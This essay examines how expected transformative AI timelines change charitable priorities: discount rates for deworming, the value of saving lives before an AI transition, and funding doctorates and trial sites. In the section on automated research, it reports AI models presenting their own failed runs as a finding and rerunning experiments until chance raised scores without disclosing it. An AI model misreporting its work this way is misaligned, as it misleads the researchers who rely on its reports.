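GiveWell (2020) built its 4% discount rate from three parts. Rising incomes account for 1.7 points, and another 0.9 points account for benefits the model leaves out that probably compound over time, such as lower stress. The other 1.4 points are one researcher's judgement of the chance that the benefits never arrive because of "major changes in economic structure, catastrophe, or political instability". A colleague who reviewed the rate thought 6% would be better, which would have reduced deworming's value by a third.

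In 2022 a critic argued on an online forum that 1.4 percentage points were too few to account for transformative AI. Cotra's median date for its arrival was then 2040, which implies a hazard of 3.8% a year, and a survey of AI researchers pointed to 2059, which implies 1.9%. Allowing for other upheavals too, the critic suggested a total discount rate of 7% on Cotra's timelines and about 5% on the survey's. Raising the rate from 4% to 5% would reduce deworming's estimated value by 19%, and raising it to 7% would reduce the value by about 45%.

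Both figures depend only on timing, so any steady benefit that starts in year eight and lasts 40 years would lose the same shares, whatever the rest of GiveWell's spreadsheet contains. SoGive, a smaller charity evaluator, found much the same. In its check, a 5% rate lowered one deworming charity's score from 13.5 to 11 times the value of giving cash. Forecasts of AI have since moved much earlier, and adding a 10% hazard to the 4% would remove 84% of the value.

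Other programmes that GiveWell recommends are less sensitive to the discount rate. *GiveWell misuses discount rates*, the critic's companion post, explains that more of their benefit comes from preventing deaths, which GiveWell does not discount.

GiveWell later commissioned Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, which recommended a rate of 4.3% in 2023. Rethink Priorities kept the 1.4 points, mostly because it had no strong reason to change them. It also found an inconsistency that has a larger effect than the extra 0.3 points. GiveWell sets the Ramsey rule's η at 1.59 in the discount rate but at 1 when it values income. Using 1 throughout would lower the rate to 2.3% and raise deworming's value by nearly half. Adding the critic's three extra points to that lower rate gives 5.3%, which puts deworming's value 24% below GiveWell's figure instead of 45% below it.

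GiveWell's discount rate was still 4% in January 2026, according to The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026), which recommended 4.3% and noted "enormous uncertainty". Two other evaluators reviewed the same work. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) reports disagreement about η and how to discount health.

In its public updates in 2026, GiveWell describes AI as a research tool, for example for checking its work for errors. It plans its spending on the assumption that the problems it works on will last. In posts alongside *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*, it set a target of at least $2.5 billion in new malaria grants from 2027 through 2032. The Metaculus median date for general AI falls within that period.

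GiveWell has moved away from deworming, but for older reasons. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reported that GiveWell took deworming off its list of top charities because the size of the benefit was too uncertain. In a grant document, *Evidence Action's Deworm the World* (2024), GiveWell judged the pills likely to be cost-effective in Pakistan and Nigeria but was unsure about Kenya and India, where fewer children now have worms. It now plans to reduce its deworming grants over time, citing the staff time they take and its low confidence in their cost-effectiveness.

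In July, Coefficient Giving, one of GiveWell's largest funders, raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It did so mainly because it expects much more money for such work in future, both from Good Ventures, its partner foundation, and from other donors. A secondary reason was that safe transformative AI could make the world far richer and "reduce the need for global health and development giving". That possibility is a reason to spend a fixed budget sooner and to favour programmes that work quickly, but even a deworming pill bought in 2026 brings most of its income gains after 2036.

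### Lost jobs, richer adults and more useful skills

A higher discount rate treats the income gain as if it ends when transformative AI arrives. In a transition that people survive, AI could reduce the gain by removing jobs, reduce it by making people rich anyway, or increase it by making health and skills more useful. For a programme that raises income by a percentage, the share that continues is roughly

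k = j × R^(1−η) × m,

where j is the fraction of the gain that survives the loss of jobs, R is again how many times richer AI makes people, and m is how much more a healthy and skilled person gains from working with AI. The estimate of m should leave out any gain already counted in j or R.

Suppose job losses eliminate half the gain (j = 0.5), incomes triple (R = 3) and AI doesn't change what health and skills are worth (m = 1). With η = 1.59, k is 0.26, and a 10% hazard reduces deworming's value by 62%. If AI doubles what health and skills are worth (m = 2), k is 0.52 and the reduction is 40%. With η = 1, higher incomes don't reduce the value of the gain, and the doubled value of health and skills exactly offsets the job losses.

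Treatment improved the Kenyan women's schooling, test scores and health more than the men's, but it barely raised the women's incomes. Hamory and colleagues suggest that women had fewer chances to use what they had gained. Women in the sample spent about three times as many hours on housework as men and were much less likely to work outside farming. If AI closes off jobs for everybody, men's income gains could shrink in the same way.

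Treated people worked about two more hours a week outside farming, and more of them lived in towns. But Hamory and colleagues found no clear shift towards any kind of employer. In the comparison group, fewer than 3% had waged jobs in manufacturing, compared with 23% in services and trade. So the gain did not depend on the export factories and call centres that poor countries may never get, though today's pupils might have relied on them more.

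The income gains also depend on which kinds of work AI replaces first. Some economists think that better childhood health raises men's wages in poor countries largely because so many jobs there need physical strength. If AI takes over office work long before robots can do manual work, programmes that make children stronger will keep more of their value than programmes that prepare them for clerical jobs, though cheap robots would remove that advantage.

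The evidence that AI makes skills more valuable is thin. In the Kenyan test of an AI business adviser described earlier, only firms that were already doing well benefited, which suggests capable people may get more out of the same tool. A person who can read, reason and recognize bad advice should also gain more from an AI teacher or doctor. But AI could help weaker workers catch up, in which case m would be below 1.

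### How long each programme takes to pay

The table compares several programmes by how much of their income benefit comes after the first ten years, with ρ = 4% and k = 0. It uses GiveWell's timing for deworming and the earlier assumptions for the donor's primary school. In the other rows, which are illustrative, people start work at 18 and gain for 40 years, and a lead campaign takes three years to win a ban, which then protects a newborn. The family that receives cash spends 60% of it in the first year and invests the rest at 10% a year for 20 years.

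| Programme | Income gains start | Share of value after year ten | Loss at the survey panel's 2.1% hazard | Loss at a 10% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for a poor family | At once | 19% | 8% | 27% |
| Secondary schooling at 14 | Year 4 | 73% | 31% | 76% |
| Deworming | Year 8 | 90% | 37% | 84% |
| Better nutrition at age one | Year 17 | 100% | 48% | 93% |
| Ban on lead in paint | Year 21 | 100% | 52% | 96% |
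| The donor's primary school | Year 23 | 100% | 54% | 96% |

The child's age matters a lot. With a 10% hazard, an income gain from feeding a one-year-old has to be about three and a half times as large as one from deworming an older child to be worth the same, compared with 1.4 times without AI. Development economists often favour investing in the first years of life because the brain and body are growing fastest, but short timelines weaken the case for doing so. A lead ban also protects children born in later years, but they will start earning even later.

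The share k that survives the transition may also be higher for programmes that protect the brain, such as nutrition and lead removal, than for programmes that teach skills, such as vocational training. AI can make a trade useless, but a child who avoids lead poisoning finds it easier to learn whatever turns out to be useful. A higher k would make up for some of the longer wait.

### Benefits that do not depend on a job

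Health and learning are valuable even to people who never earn anything from them. GiveWell assigns 2.3 points to preventing the equivalent of one year of complete ill health, so deworming's income gain of 0.27 points is worth about six weeks of full health. If AI reduces that income gain by 84%, about one week of full health would match what remains. Programmes that prevent lasting disability or brain damage can easily provide more than that. Deworming might not, because most infections are mild.

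Some other benefits reach the next generation. In *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming*, Walker, Huang and colleagues found that children of the treated pupils were 22% less likely to die before the age of five, or 17 fewer deaths per 1,000 births. Suppose each treated person has two children and GiveWell gives about 100 points for each death prevented. Even if GiveWell kept only 13% of this result, as it does for the income result, the deaths prevented would score 0.44 points, compared with 0.27 from income.

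AI could still reduce that benefit. A ten-year-old treated in 2027 might have children between 2037 and 2052, when better medicines could be saving many of them anyway. Walker and colleagues also attribute part of the fall in deaths to the parents' higher living standards, and that part depends on the parents finding work.

Pandemic school closures show how an upheaval can interrupt such gains. In Innovations for Poverty Action's *Assessing the Intergenerational Impacts of Deworming on Child Health & Development*, parents who had been dewormed as children reported that their own children were healthier and had better social and emotional development. Their older children also scored higher on cognitive tests, except those who lost the most schooling to COVID-19 closures, so the cognitive gains seem to have depended on schools staying open.

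Dupret, McGuire and colleagues (2022), in *A can of worms*, found no significant long-term effect of deworming on happiness. If the income gain disappears, deworming therefore offers little to a donor who cares mainly about how people feel, but it still offers a good deal to one who cares about preventing deaths.

Funders have only begun to work out how AI should change these comparisons. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offers grants for research on whether transformative AI justifies "significantly different weights on health relative to income". GiveWell says doubling the value it places on consumption would lead it to fund more programmes that raise incomes and fewer that save lives. If AI makes later income less valuable, GiveWell should shift its grants towards programmes that save lives.

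### What would change the ranking

A researcher at another charity evaluator, asked whether its models should discount for AI, was sceptical of both extinction and "extremely rosy" growth forecasts. The evaluator already allowed for global catastrophes in general. The researcher accepted that growth of 10% a year would lower the value of programmes that raise incomes, but thought it would lower the value of health programmes much less. Much richer populations might suffer more from diseases of affluence, which would make preventing those diseases more worthwhile.

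The record of recent forecasts supports this scepticism about growth more than it supports scepticism about AI progress. AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, but it has not yet had the large effect on output or employment that would make Kenyan workers rich. So a donor can expect powerful AI soon and still doubt that a pupil in Busia will be three times richer in 2040.

Estimates unrelated to AI could change deworming's ranking just as much. If the income gain stops after year 25, as Hamory and colleagues cautiously assumed, GiveWell's estimate falls by 38%, about as much as it would under the survey panel's AI hazard. SoGive's *Economic losers* argued that healthier workers may partly take jobs from their neighbours, and mainly for that reason lowered its estimate of deworming's value from 12–19 times that of cash to 6–10 times. The researchers behind the Kenyan trial have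 begun another survey, which could settle whether the income gain lasts. They posted its *Pre-analysis Plan* in September 2025.

A donor can combine these estimates to compare deworming with cash. SoGive's check put deworming at 13.5 times as good as cash. If no benefits survive the transition (k = 0), that falls to 9.3 times at the survey panel's hazard and 3 times at a 10% hazard. If the transition comes at the Metaculus median date of November 2030, it falls to 1.2 times. If 30% of the benefits of both programmes survive, the figure at a 10% hazard is 6.9 times instead of 3.

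If we start from SoGive's lower range instead, deworming is only 1.3 to 2.2 times as good as cash at a 10% hazard with k = 0. With a lead that small, a slightly earlier forecast or evidence that the gain fades would be enough to make cash the better option.

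## Saving lives now so that people live to benefit from AI

Short AI timelines reduce the value of an income gain that starts in 2040, but they may increase the value of keeping a child alive until then. If AI ends ageing and most disease, a child who dies of malaria in 2029 loses far more than the 60 or so years of life usually counted. According to GiveWell, more than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries. At that rate, about 40 million would die before a transition ten years away.

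### Malaria nets against cash

Cleo Nardo made the case by comparing two ways to spend $5,000. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) could use it to buy nets that save the life of a five-year-old in Zambia. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, could use it to give five Kenyan families a year's income each. Nardo asked readers to imagine that they were indifferent between the two before they thought about AI. Expecting superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, should lead them to prefer the nets, because the child would gain a longer and better life than they had assumed, while the cash would improve only a small part of the families' lives.

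Nardo illustrated this with a model that uses made-up numbers. In the model, people now get one unit of welfare a year and live to 80. Superintelligence arrives in 50 years with probability p, after which they get 1,000 units a year and live to 1,000. The benefit to a person is the rise in the natural logarithm of their lifetime welfare, so doubling lifetime welfare counts the same for everyone.

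Without superintelligence, the nets raise the child's total from 5 units to 80, a benefit of ln(80/5) = 2.77. The cash goes to ten adults and raises each one's total from 80 to 160, a benefit of 0.69 each, or 6.93 altogether. With superintelligence, the nets raise the child's total from 5 to about 950,000, a benefit of 12.15. The adults would have about 950,000 units each anyway, and the cash adds only 50 to each total, so all ten together gain 0.0005.

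| Chance of superintelligence | Benefit of nets | Benefit of cash | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8 | 6.9 | Cash, by 2.5 times |
| 25% | 5.1 | 5.2 | About equal |
| 50% | 7.5 | 3.5 | Nets, by 2.2 times |
| 100% | 12.2 | 0.0005 | Nets, by 23,000 times |

Most of that factor of 23,000 comes from the fall in the value of cash, since the value of saving the child rises only 4.4-fold. Cash becomes almost worthless because the model compares each gain with the person's whole lifetime, so a family's hunger in 2030 hardly matters if they will be rich in 2080. That implication is hard to accept, but even if cash keeps its full 6.93 whatever happens, the nets still overtake it once p passes 44%. Even this comparison favors cash, because the model assumes that one year's income doubles a person's welfare for life.

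Many donors already prefer the nets. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* estimates very roughly that $10,000 could prevent two children's deaths from malaria or double 15 very poor people's consumption for a year. GiveWell assigns roughly 100 points to preventing a death and one to each doubling, which makes malaria prevention about 13 times as good as cash. In a 2025 survey for GiveWell, IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, about a quarter of Kenyan respondents went further, saying that no number of cash transfers would be worth more than saving one more child. Nardo's argument therefore matters most to donors who currently put income or happiness first.

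### How many years a saved life might gain

A donor can estimate the effect of AI on a saved child's life expectancy by multiplying four numbers:

extra expected years = chance of living to the transition × chance it goes well × chance of access × added years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a figure for the last of these in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that medicine after a successful transition would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. At that constant rate, a person would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

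Suppose a child has an 80% chance of living to the transition, a 25% chance that it goes well, and a 25% chance of getting the new medicine. The combined chance is 5%, which adds 70 expected years, or 68 after allowing for the 40 or so years the person would still have had without the medicine. This more than doubles the 60 years the child would otherwise gain. Coefficient Giving now aims to fund health programmes that save a year of healthy life for $100 or less. By that standard, it would pay up to $6,000 to save the child if it ignored the extra years from AI, and up to $13,000 if it counted them.

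Bostrom's paper is about when to launch superintelligence, so applying it to charity is a further step. He compares people's life expectancy if developers launch now, later or never. In the simplest case, launching now raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. At that threshold, a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years, roughly what people can expect without superintelligence. Bostrom adds that this does not by itself support any policy.

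One critic pointed out that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people to give the rest very long lives. This objection is much weaker against buying nets. Launching superintelligence imposes a gamble on everyone, while a donor who buys a net only helps a child live long enough to benefit if other people's gamble succeeds.

The result depends heavily on the combined chance. A 5% chance adds more years than the child's ordinary lifespan, but a 0.1% chance adds only 1.4 years, which would hardly affect a donor's choice. The only data behind the first three numbers show that most children who survive malaria can expect to live another decade. Access is probably the condition a poor child is least likely to meet, since GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that without mass campaigns only about a quarter of children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC)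 would sleep under even a simple net.

### When extinction is likely

A bad transition would also take away the ordinary years that donors expect a saved child to have. Suppose the transition is ten years away and the child would otherwise have lived for 60. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, and survivors like this child have a 5% chance of a 1,400-year life and otherwise live out the remaining 50 years, then saving the child adds

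10 + (1 − x) × (0.05 × 1,400 + 0.95 × 50)

expected years. That is about 128 years if extinction is impossible, 69 if its chance is 50%, and 34 if its chance is 80%. Above about 57%, AI makes saving a child less valuable than it would be in a world without AI.

Nardo thought the argument would still persuade someone who expected an 80% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of very long and good lives, and a 10% chance that life goes on as usual. On the same assumptions about timing, those odds give 155 expected years if every survivor gets the new medicine in the good case. If a poor child has only a one-in-four chance of getting it, the expected figure falls to 54, slightly less than the 60 that the donor started with.

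Very short timelines make it clearer how much the case for saving lives now depends on a good outcome. Nardo imagined a 99% chance that everyone dies next year and a 1% chance of extreme longevity, and still preferred removing a person's 10% risk of dying from malaria that year to doubling their consumption. With a lifespan of 1,000 years, removing that risk gains one expected year (10% × 1% × 1,000), almost all of it from the 1% chance. If extinction were certain, removing the risk would gain at most about a tenth of a year, and many people would reasonably choose the money.

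### How much the extra years count

The calculations so far count every year of life equally, however distant. Bostrom also models people who care less about later years. With a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years at the time of the transition is worth only about 33 present years, compared with 18 for an ordinary life expectancy of 40. The difference is about 14 years, and a 5% chance of gaining it is worth 0.7 of a year. For a donor who discounts at that rate, the case for saving lives now therefore depends on life becoming much better, not just longer.

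Some people think that a life is complete at around 70 and further years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and argues that it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that people can value life well beyond 70, but it is little evidence of whether they would value their 900th year as much as their 80th.

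Philosophers also disagree about how bad death is at different ages. *The elephant in the bednet*, by Plant, McGuire and Dupret, compares three accounts. Deprivationists hold that death is bad because the person misses the good life they would have had, so the youngest usually lose the most. On the time-relative interest account, the loss also depends on how strongly the person is connected to their future self through memories, plans and character. A baby has few such connections and so loses less than an older child. Epicureans hold that death is not bad for the person who dies, because nothing can be bad for someone who no longer exists.

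The choice of view matters even without AI. Saving a five-year-old who would live another 65 years counts as 65 years under deprivationism. It counts as 21 years under the time-relative account if people become fully connected to their future selves at 15, and as 12 years if they do so at 25. The table applies these views to the child with a 5% chance of a 1,400-year life.

| How the extra years count | Extra years from AI |
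|---|---|
| All years count equally | About 70 |
| 0.1% discount rate, as in the Stern Review | 27 |
| 3% discount rate | 0.7 |
| 3% discount rate, later life twice as good | 2.3 |
| 3% discount rate, later life ten times as good | 15 |
| Time-relative account, full connection at 25 | 13 |
| Years after 70 add nothing | 0 |
| Epicureanism | 0 |

The figure of 13 may be too high, because it applies the same reduction to every future year, based on the child's age now. A person aged 900 might remember almost nothing of their childhood, so someone who cares about connection should probably give the later centuries even less weight.

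AI could also make disagreement about the neutral point less important. This is the level of life satisfaction at which life is neither good nor bad for a person, and Plant and colleagues have to choose one to value a saved life. They expect people saved by AMF's nets to rate their lives at about 4.95 out of 10. If the neutral point is 0 and deprivationism is right, the nets do 11 times as much good as cash. If it is 5, the extra years of life are slightly bad, and cash does more good than the nets. But a 5% chance of 1,400 years at a satisfaction of 9 would make the nets about 12 times as good as cash even with a neutral point of 5.

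All these calculations count benefits to people who already exist. One of Nardo's readers objected that, after a good transition, AI could help create as many happy people as anyone wanted, so the total would hardly depend on who had survived until then. Another suggested that if people set aside a fixed amount of resources for human welfare, one more survivor would slightly shorten everyone else's life. Nardo replied that killing 1,000 infants would be terrible even if their parents later had 1,000 more. This example is a good reason to care about a child alive now, but it doesn't show that the child's extra centuries matter more than those of a person created later. A donor who is unsure could give the AI bonus partial weight.

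### Adults gain more than the usual weights allow

Nardo's example is a child, but the argument raises the value of saving older people even more. GiveWell gives 134 points for saving a five-year-old, its highest value for any age. A newborn counts for 84, and after age nine the value falls gradually to 12. One reason for such a decline is that older people have fewer years left. If a good transition restored everyone to the health of a 20-year-old, a 70-year-old who reached it could expect to live as many more years as a child.

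Without AI, saving a child with 60 years left adds six times as many years as saving a 70-year-old with ten. If the child has a 5% combined chance of a 1,400-year life, that adds 70 expected years. If the 70-year-old is half as likely to live to the transition, their combined chance is 2.5%, which adds 35. The totals are then 130 and 45 years, so saving the child adds only about three times as many. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore look again at cheap treatments for adults, such as blood-pressure pills, as well as nets for children.

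### Nets or AI safety

A reader of Cook's *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* thought it "almost seems like parody" for a funder to expect AGI soon and spend money on quick improvements in welfare instead of preparing for it. The same objection is at least as strong against buying bednets in the hope that the people they save will live 1,400 years, because a donor could use that money to make a good AI transition more likely.

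GiveWell's largest grant shows how small that improvement would need to be. In May 2026, GiveWell gave AMF $276 million for nets in the DRC, which it expects to prevent about 67,000 deaths at roughly $4,100 each. At 130 expected years per life, including the AI bonus, that comes to 8.7 million years. If everyone alive today has the same 80% chance of reaching the transition and 25% chance of access, a good transition is worth 280 expected years to each of eight billion people. Spending the $276 million on AI safety would then match the nets if it raised the chance of a good transition by about four in a million.

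Nobody knows whether $276 million would achieve that, and some safety work may do harm. The evidence for nets is much better. According to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, a year of effective protection reduces a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the place. But a donor who doubles the estimated value of nets based on a guess about AI can't then dismiss AI safety on the grounds that its benefits are guesswork.

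Nardo accepts that people who want to maximise happiness should consider work on surviving the transition, but also wants to help particular people who are alive today. This only partly justifies preferring nets, since a safe transition would help people alive today too. The bonus is most useful to donors who have already decided to spend on global health, because it is a reason to favour saving lives over raising incomes.

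### Protection for a few years

If a cure or a much longer life may be only a few years away, keeping someone alive until then could be worth a lot even if the protection doesn't last. Another reader of Cook's post suggested mosquito nets that are much cheaper but work for only a year, and paying for HIV treatment that might be too expensive for a lifetime but worthwhile for a year.

Cheaper, less durable nets would probably be a bad buy. On GiveWell's figures, a net costs about $2.25 to buy and about $4.40 including delivery, so halving the purchase price would save only about a quarter of the total. In the DRC, more than 80% of young children sleep under a net just after a campaign, about 50% two years later and 20% after three years, so a net that worked for only one year would lose roughly half the protection. Buying such nets would make sense only if the donor were confident that something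 better would reach the family within about a year.

Replacing ordinary nets more often looks better. About half of the nets in the DRC are no longer in good condition after 18 months, much sooner than the three years in the earlier examples, but campaigns are 30 to 40 months apart. GiveWell has set aside $54 million for 12 million extra nets in five provinces with high rates of malaria, where it wants a campaign every two years. AI was not a reason for this decision, which GiveWell made because children are dying now. But the plan also suits a donor who thinks the next few years matter most, and the nets will still have saved lives if AI arrives late.

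The case for HIV treatment holds even if nobody lives for 1,400 years. Suppose a patient would need pills for 40 years, but AI finds a cure that reaches them after eight. Donors then pay for eight years of pills instead of 40, which cuts the cost of treatment per year of life by 80%, not counting the cost of the cure. If the cure takes another 14 years to reach the patient, as HIV drugs did for many Africans, the saving falls to 45%.

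But if AI arrives later than expected and a patient's treatment ends after a year, the patient may die before a cure exists. A funder who starts such a programme should therefore keep enough money to continue it, or arrange for someone else to do so. Work that already runs in short cycles needs little change. In a discussion titled *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, an AMF employee, speaking personally, said that AI timelines make no difference to the daily work of distributing nets, though staff closely follow new vaccines, insecticides and genetic changes to mosquitoes. AMF can reconsider its plans before each campaign, and a child who survives until the next one may live to benefit from whatever replaces the nets.

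## Training researchers and building scientific institutions

A student who begins a doctorate in late 2026 will probably finish around 2031. According to Metaculus forecasts, general AI is slightly more likely than not to arrive before then. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher as early as 2027, when the student would have barely started. The funder may therefore be paying to train someone for work that will no longer need a person.

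Suppose the graduate does useful research for 35 years after a five-year doctorate. With a 10% hazard, ρ = 4% and k = 0, the doctorate loses 77% of its value, compared with 13% for a three-year grant to a trained researcher. At the survey panel's 2.1% hazard, the doctorate loses 31%. Students also do research while they train, but if they do half as much as a graduate, the loss at the 10% hazard only falls to 70%.

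Setting k to zero assumes that AI takes over all of a researcher's work at once. By late 2026, AI was extremely good at some of that work and still unreliable at the rest.

### Automated research in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

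The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. AI helped with the verification too. Sutherland ran a set of checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and one of the programs checked the whole proof in 28 minutes.

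Understanding the proof will take much longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, written with the help of AI models from three companies. Two days after the announcement, it still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove outright.

In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Famous problems can cost far more. Lozano-Robledo (2026), in *What should we tell our students?*, puts OpenAI's spending on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids move, at about $15 million. He also complains that AI companies never discuss what they spend on failed attempts.

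AI does worse at research whose results a computer can't check as easily. Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

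*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake in the October round. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two slightly older models 3,000 hours of computing each on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, the better attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a higher score. Neither write-up was open about this, so the researchers had to check everything. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still couldn't match its results, which suggests that AI finds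 it hard to carry out an idea even when someone else supplies it.

### Which tasks still need people

The table divides research into six parts. The last column assumes that AI keeps making ideas cheaper.

| Part of research | Who does it in late 2026 | Effect of cheaper ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Mostly people, though AI is improving | Good choices matter more |
| Producing ideas | AI in much of mathematics, people and AI elsewhere | Ideas become plentiful |
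| Running experiments | AI writes code and analyses data but often designs experiments badly | Laboratories and computing run short |
| Gathering data | Mostly people and their instruments | New data run short |
| Checking results | Computers for proofs, people for most other work | Reliable checking runs short |
| Deciding what to do with results | People | Decisions pile up |

OpenAI's model worked on open problems, so mathematicians had already chosen most of its questions. AI companies still rely on people to choose questions in their own research. According to heeki's summary in *moving faster than policy*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems by May 2026, and engineers shipped eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Claude was still worse than people at choosing which problems to work on, but the gap was narrowing.

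Even in mathematics, a person has to check that the computer has proved the right thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice. But in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure what a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, had proved.

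People also have to decide what to do with all this output. Some AI enthusiasts want to translate all of mathematics into Lean as fast as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) like the aim but think doing it badly would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

A student starting now needs to know which of these jobs will still need people in 2031. AI's weakness at designing experiments may well be gone by then. The best models scored 65% on Epoch's tasks in October and 82% in November, although the rounds may have differed in difficulty. Other jobs will probably last longer, because trials will still have to follow patients for years and a legally authorized agency will still have to approve each medicine.

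Madore gives a different reason to keep training people, arguing in *Letter to a worried student* (2026) that understanding is a human activity, so a computer's solution serves no purpose unless people understand it. That is convincing if the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, but a patient can benefit from a drug that nobody understands. So the argument is a better reason to keep funding doctorates in number theory than in cancer research.

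### When AI makes a researcher more productive

If AI speeds up some of the work and people still have to do the rest, each researcher can finish more projects. Let f be the share of the work that AI speeds up and s the factor by which it does so. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s].

If AI does 40% of a researcher's work ten times as fast, the researcher finishes 1.56 times as many projects, and if it does 90% of the work at that speed, the researcher finishes 5.3 times as many.

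This could make a doctorate more valuable for a while. Suppose graduates are 1.56 times as productive for ten years after the transition, and then AI takes over everything. At the 10% hazard, the doctorate loses 27% of its value instead of 77%. If the additional projects are only half as useful as the others, it loses 36%.

The length of this period matters at least as much as the gain in productivity. If graduates become 5.3 times as productive but AI takes over the rest of their work after two years, the doctorate loses 51%. Mathematicians may be closer to this case, because much of their work needs no laboratory or patients. A biologist who runs field studies might gain less at first but stay useful for longer.

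### What climate students should learn

The preprint *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* raises these questions for climate science, where research often takes decades to pay off. It points out that technological risks may arrive sooner than many climate impacts, and describes three broad scenarios for AI. It considers changes to graduate education, research communication, and collaboration with AI safety researchers, but does not advocate any single response.

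That caution makes sense for a whole field, but a department still has to decide how many students to admit and what to teach them. Shortening the degree in response to short AI timelines helps only a little. Cutting a doctorate from five years to three reduces the loss at the 10% hazard from 77% to 72%, because most of the career still comes after the degree.

Changing the order of the work may help more. At that hazard, a student has an 82% chance of completing the first two years before the transition and a 61% chance of completing all five. A student who spends the first two years measuring a shrinking glacier leaves a record that AI can't collect once the ice has gone. Learning to write standard modelling code in that time would leave much less, since AI already does that well. Students still need to know enough about models to notice when AI has misused one, but they could learn this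 by checking AI's work on their own measurements.

Mathematicians are also rethinking the doctorate. In September 2026, 24 of them met for Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) and wrote recommendations for each department to use as a starting point for discussion. Since then, the OpenAI manuscripts and the Riemann proof have given departments more reason to revise their programmes often.

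### Trial sites and regulators in Africa

Checkers could certify the Riemann proof in a day only because people had already built Mathlib, a library of Lean mathematics that experts check carefully. Mathlib contained a vetted statement of the hypothesis, so the checkers only had to confirm that the new code proved it. The library lacks some of the definitions needed for the Hodge conjecture, and one attempt to state that conjecture needs over 10,000 extra lines of code. Mathlib was a long-horizon investment that became much more valuable once AI could produce proofs faster than people could read them.

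Clinical trial sites and drug regulators in Africa could gain value in the same way if AI multiplies the number of candidate drugs. Researchers have to test a malaria vaccine where people catch malaria, so spare trial capacity in Boston would not be enough. Mousa's list of investments that take a long time to build also includes health data on people whom existing records tend to leave out.

Suppose a group of African countries can run 20 trials a year, and researchers want to test 25 treatments there each year. A funder spends ten years building trial sites and training regulators, which doubles the capacity to 40. Without AI, the investment allows only five more trials a year, and 15 places stay empty. If AI quadruples the number of treatments to 100, the investment allows 20 more trials a year. It then does four times as much good each year as it would without AI (k = 4), provided that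 the extra trials are as useful as the others.

With a 10% annual hazard rate for transformative AI (h) and a 4% discount rate (ρ), a permanent benefit that starts in year ten keeps only 11% of its value if AI's arrival ends the benefit (k = 0). If AI's arrival quadruples the benefit (k = 4), the investment is worth 3.7 times as much as it would be without AI. A funder who is unsure which will happen should expect AI to raise the investment's value if the chance of quadrupling is above 25%.

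The good case could fail even if AI designs many more drugs. If the drugs work so well that each trial needs only a fifth as many patients, the existing sites can test all 100 treatments and the new sites add nothing. So the new sites gain value only if the number of treatments grows by a larger factor than the trials shrink. The extra treatments may also be worse on average. If they are half as likely to work, k is 2 instead of 4.

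Regulators also have to keep up with the extra drug applications, though AI could help officials read them. Inspectors and a clear legal power to approve or refuse drugs will therefore probably keep their value better than additional staff hired to read applications.

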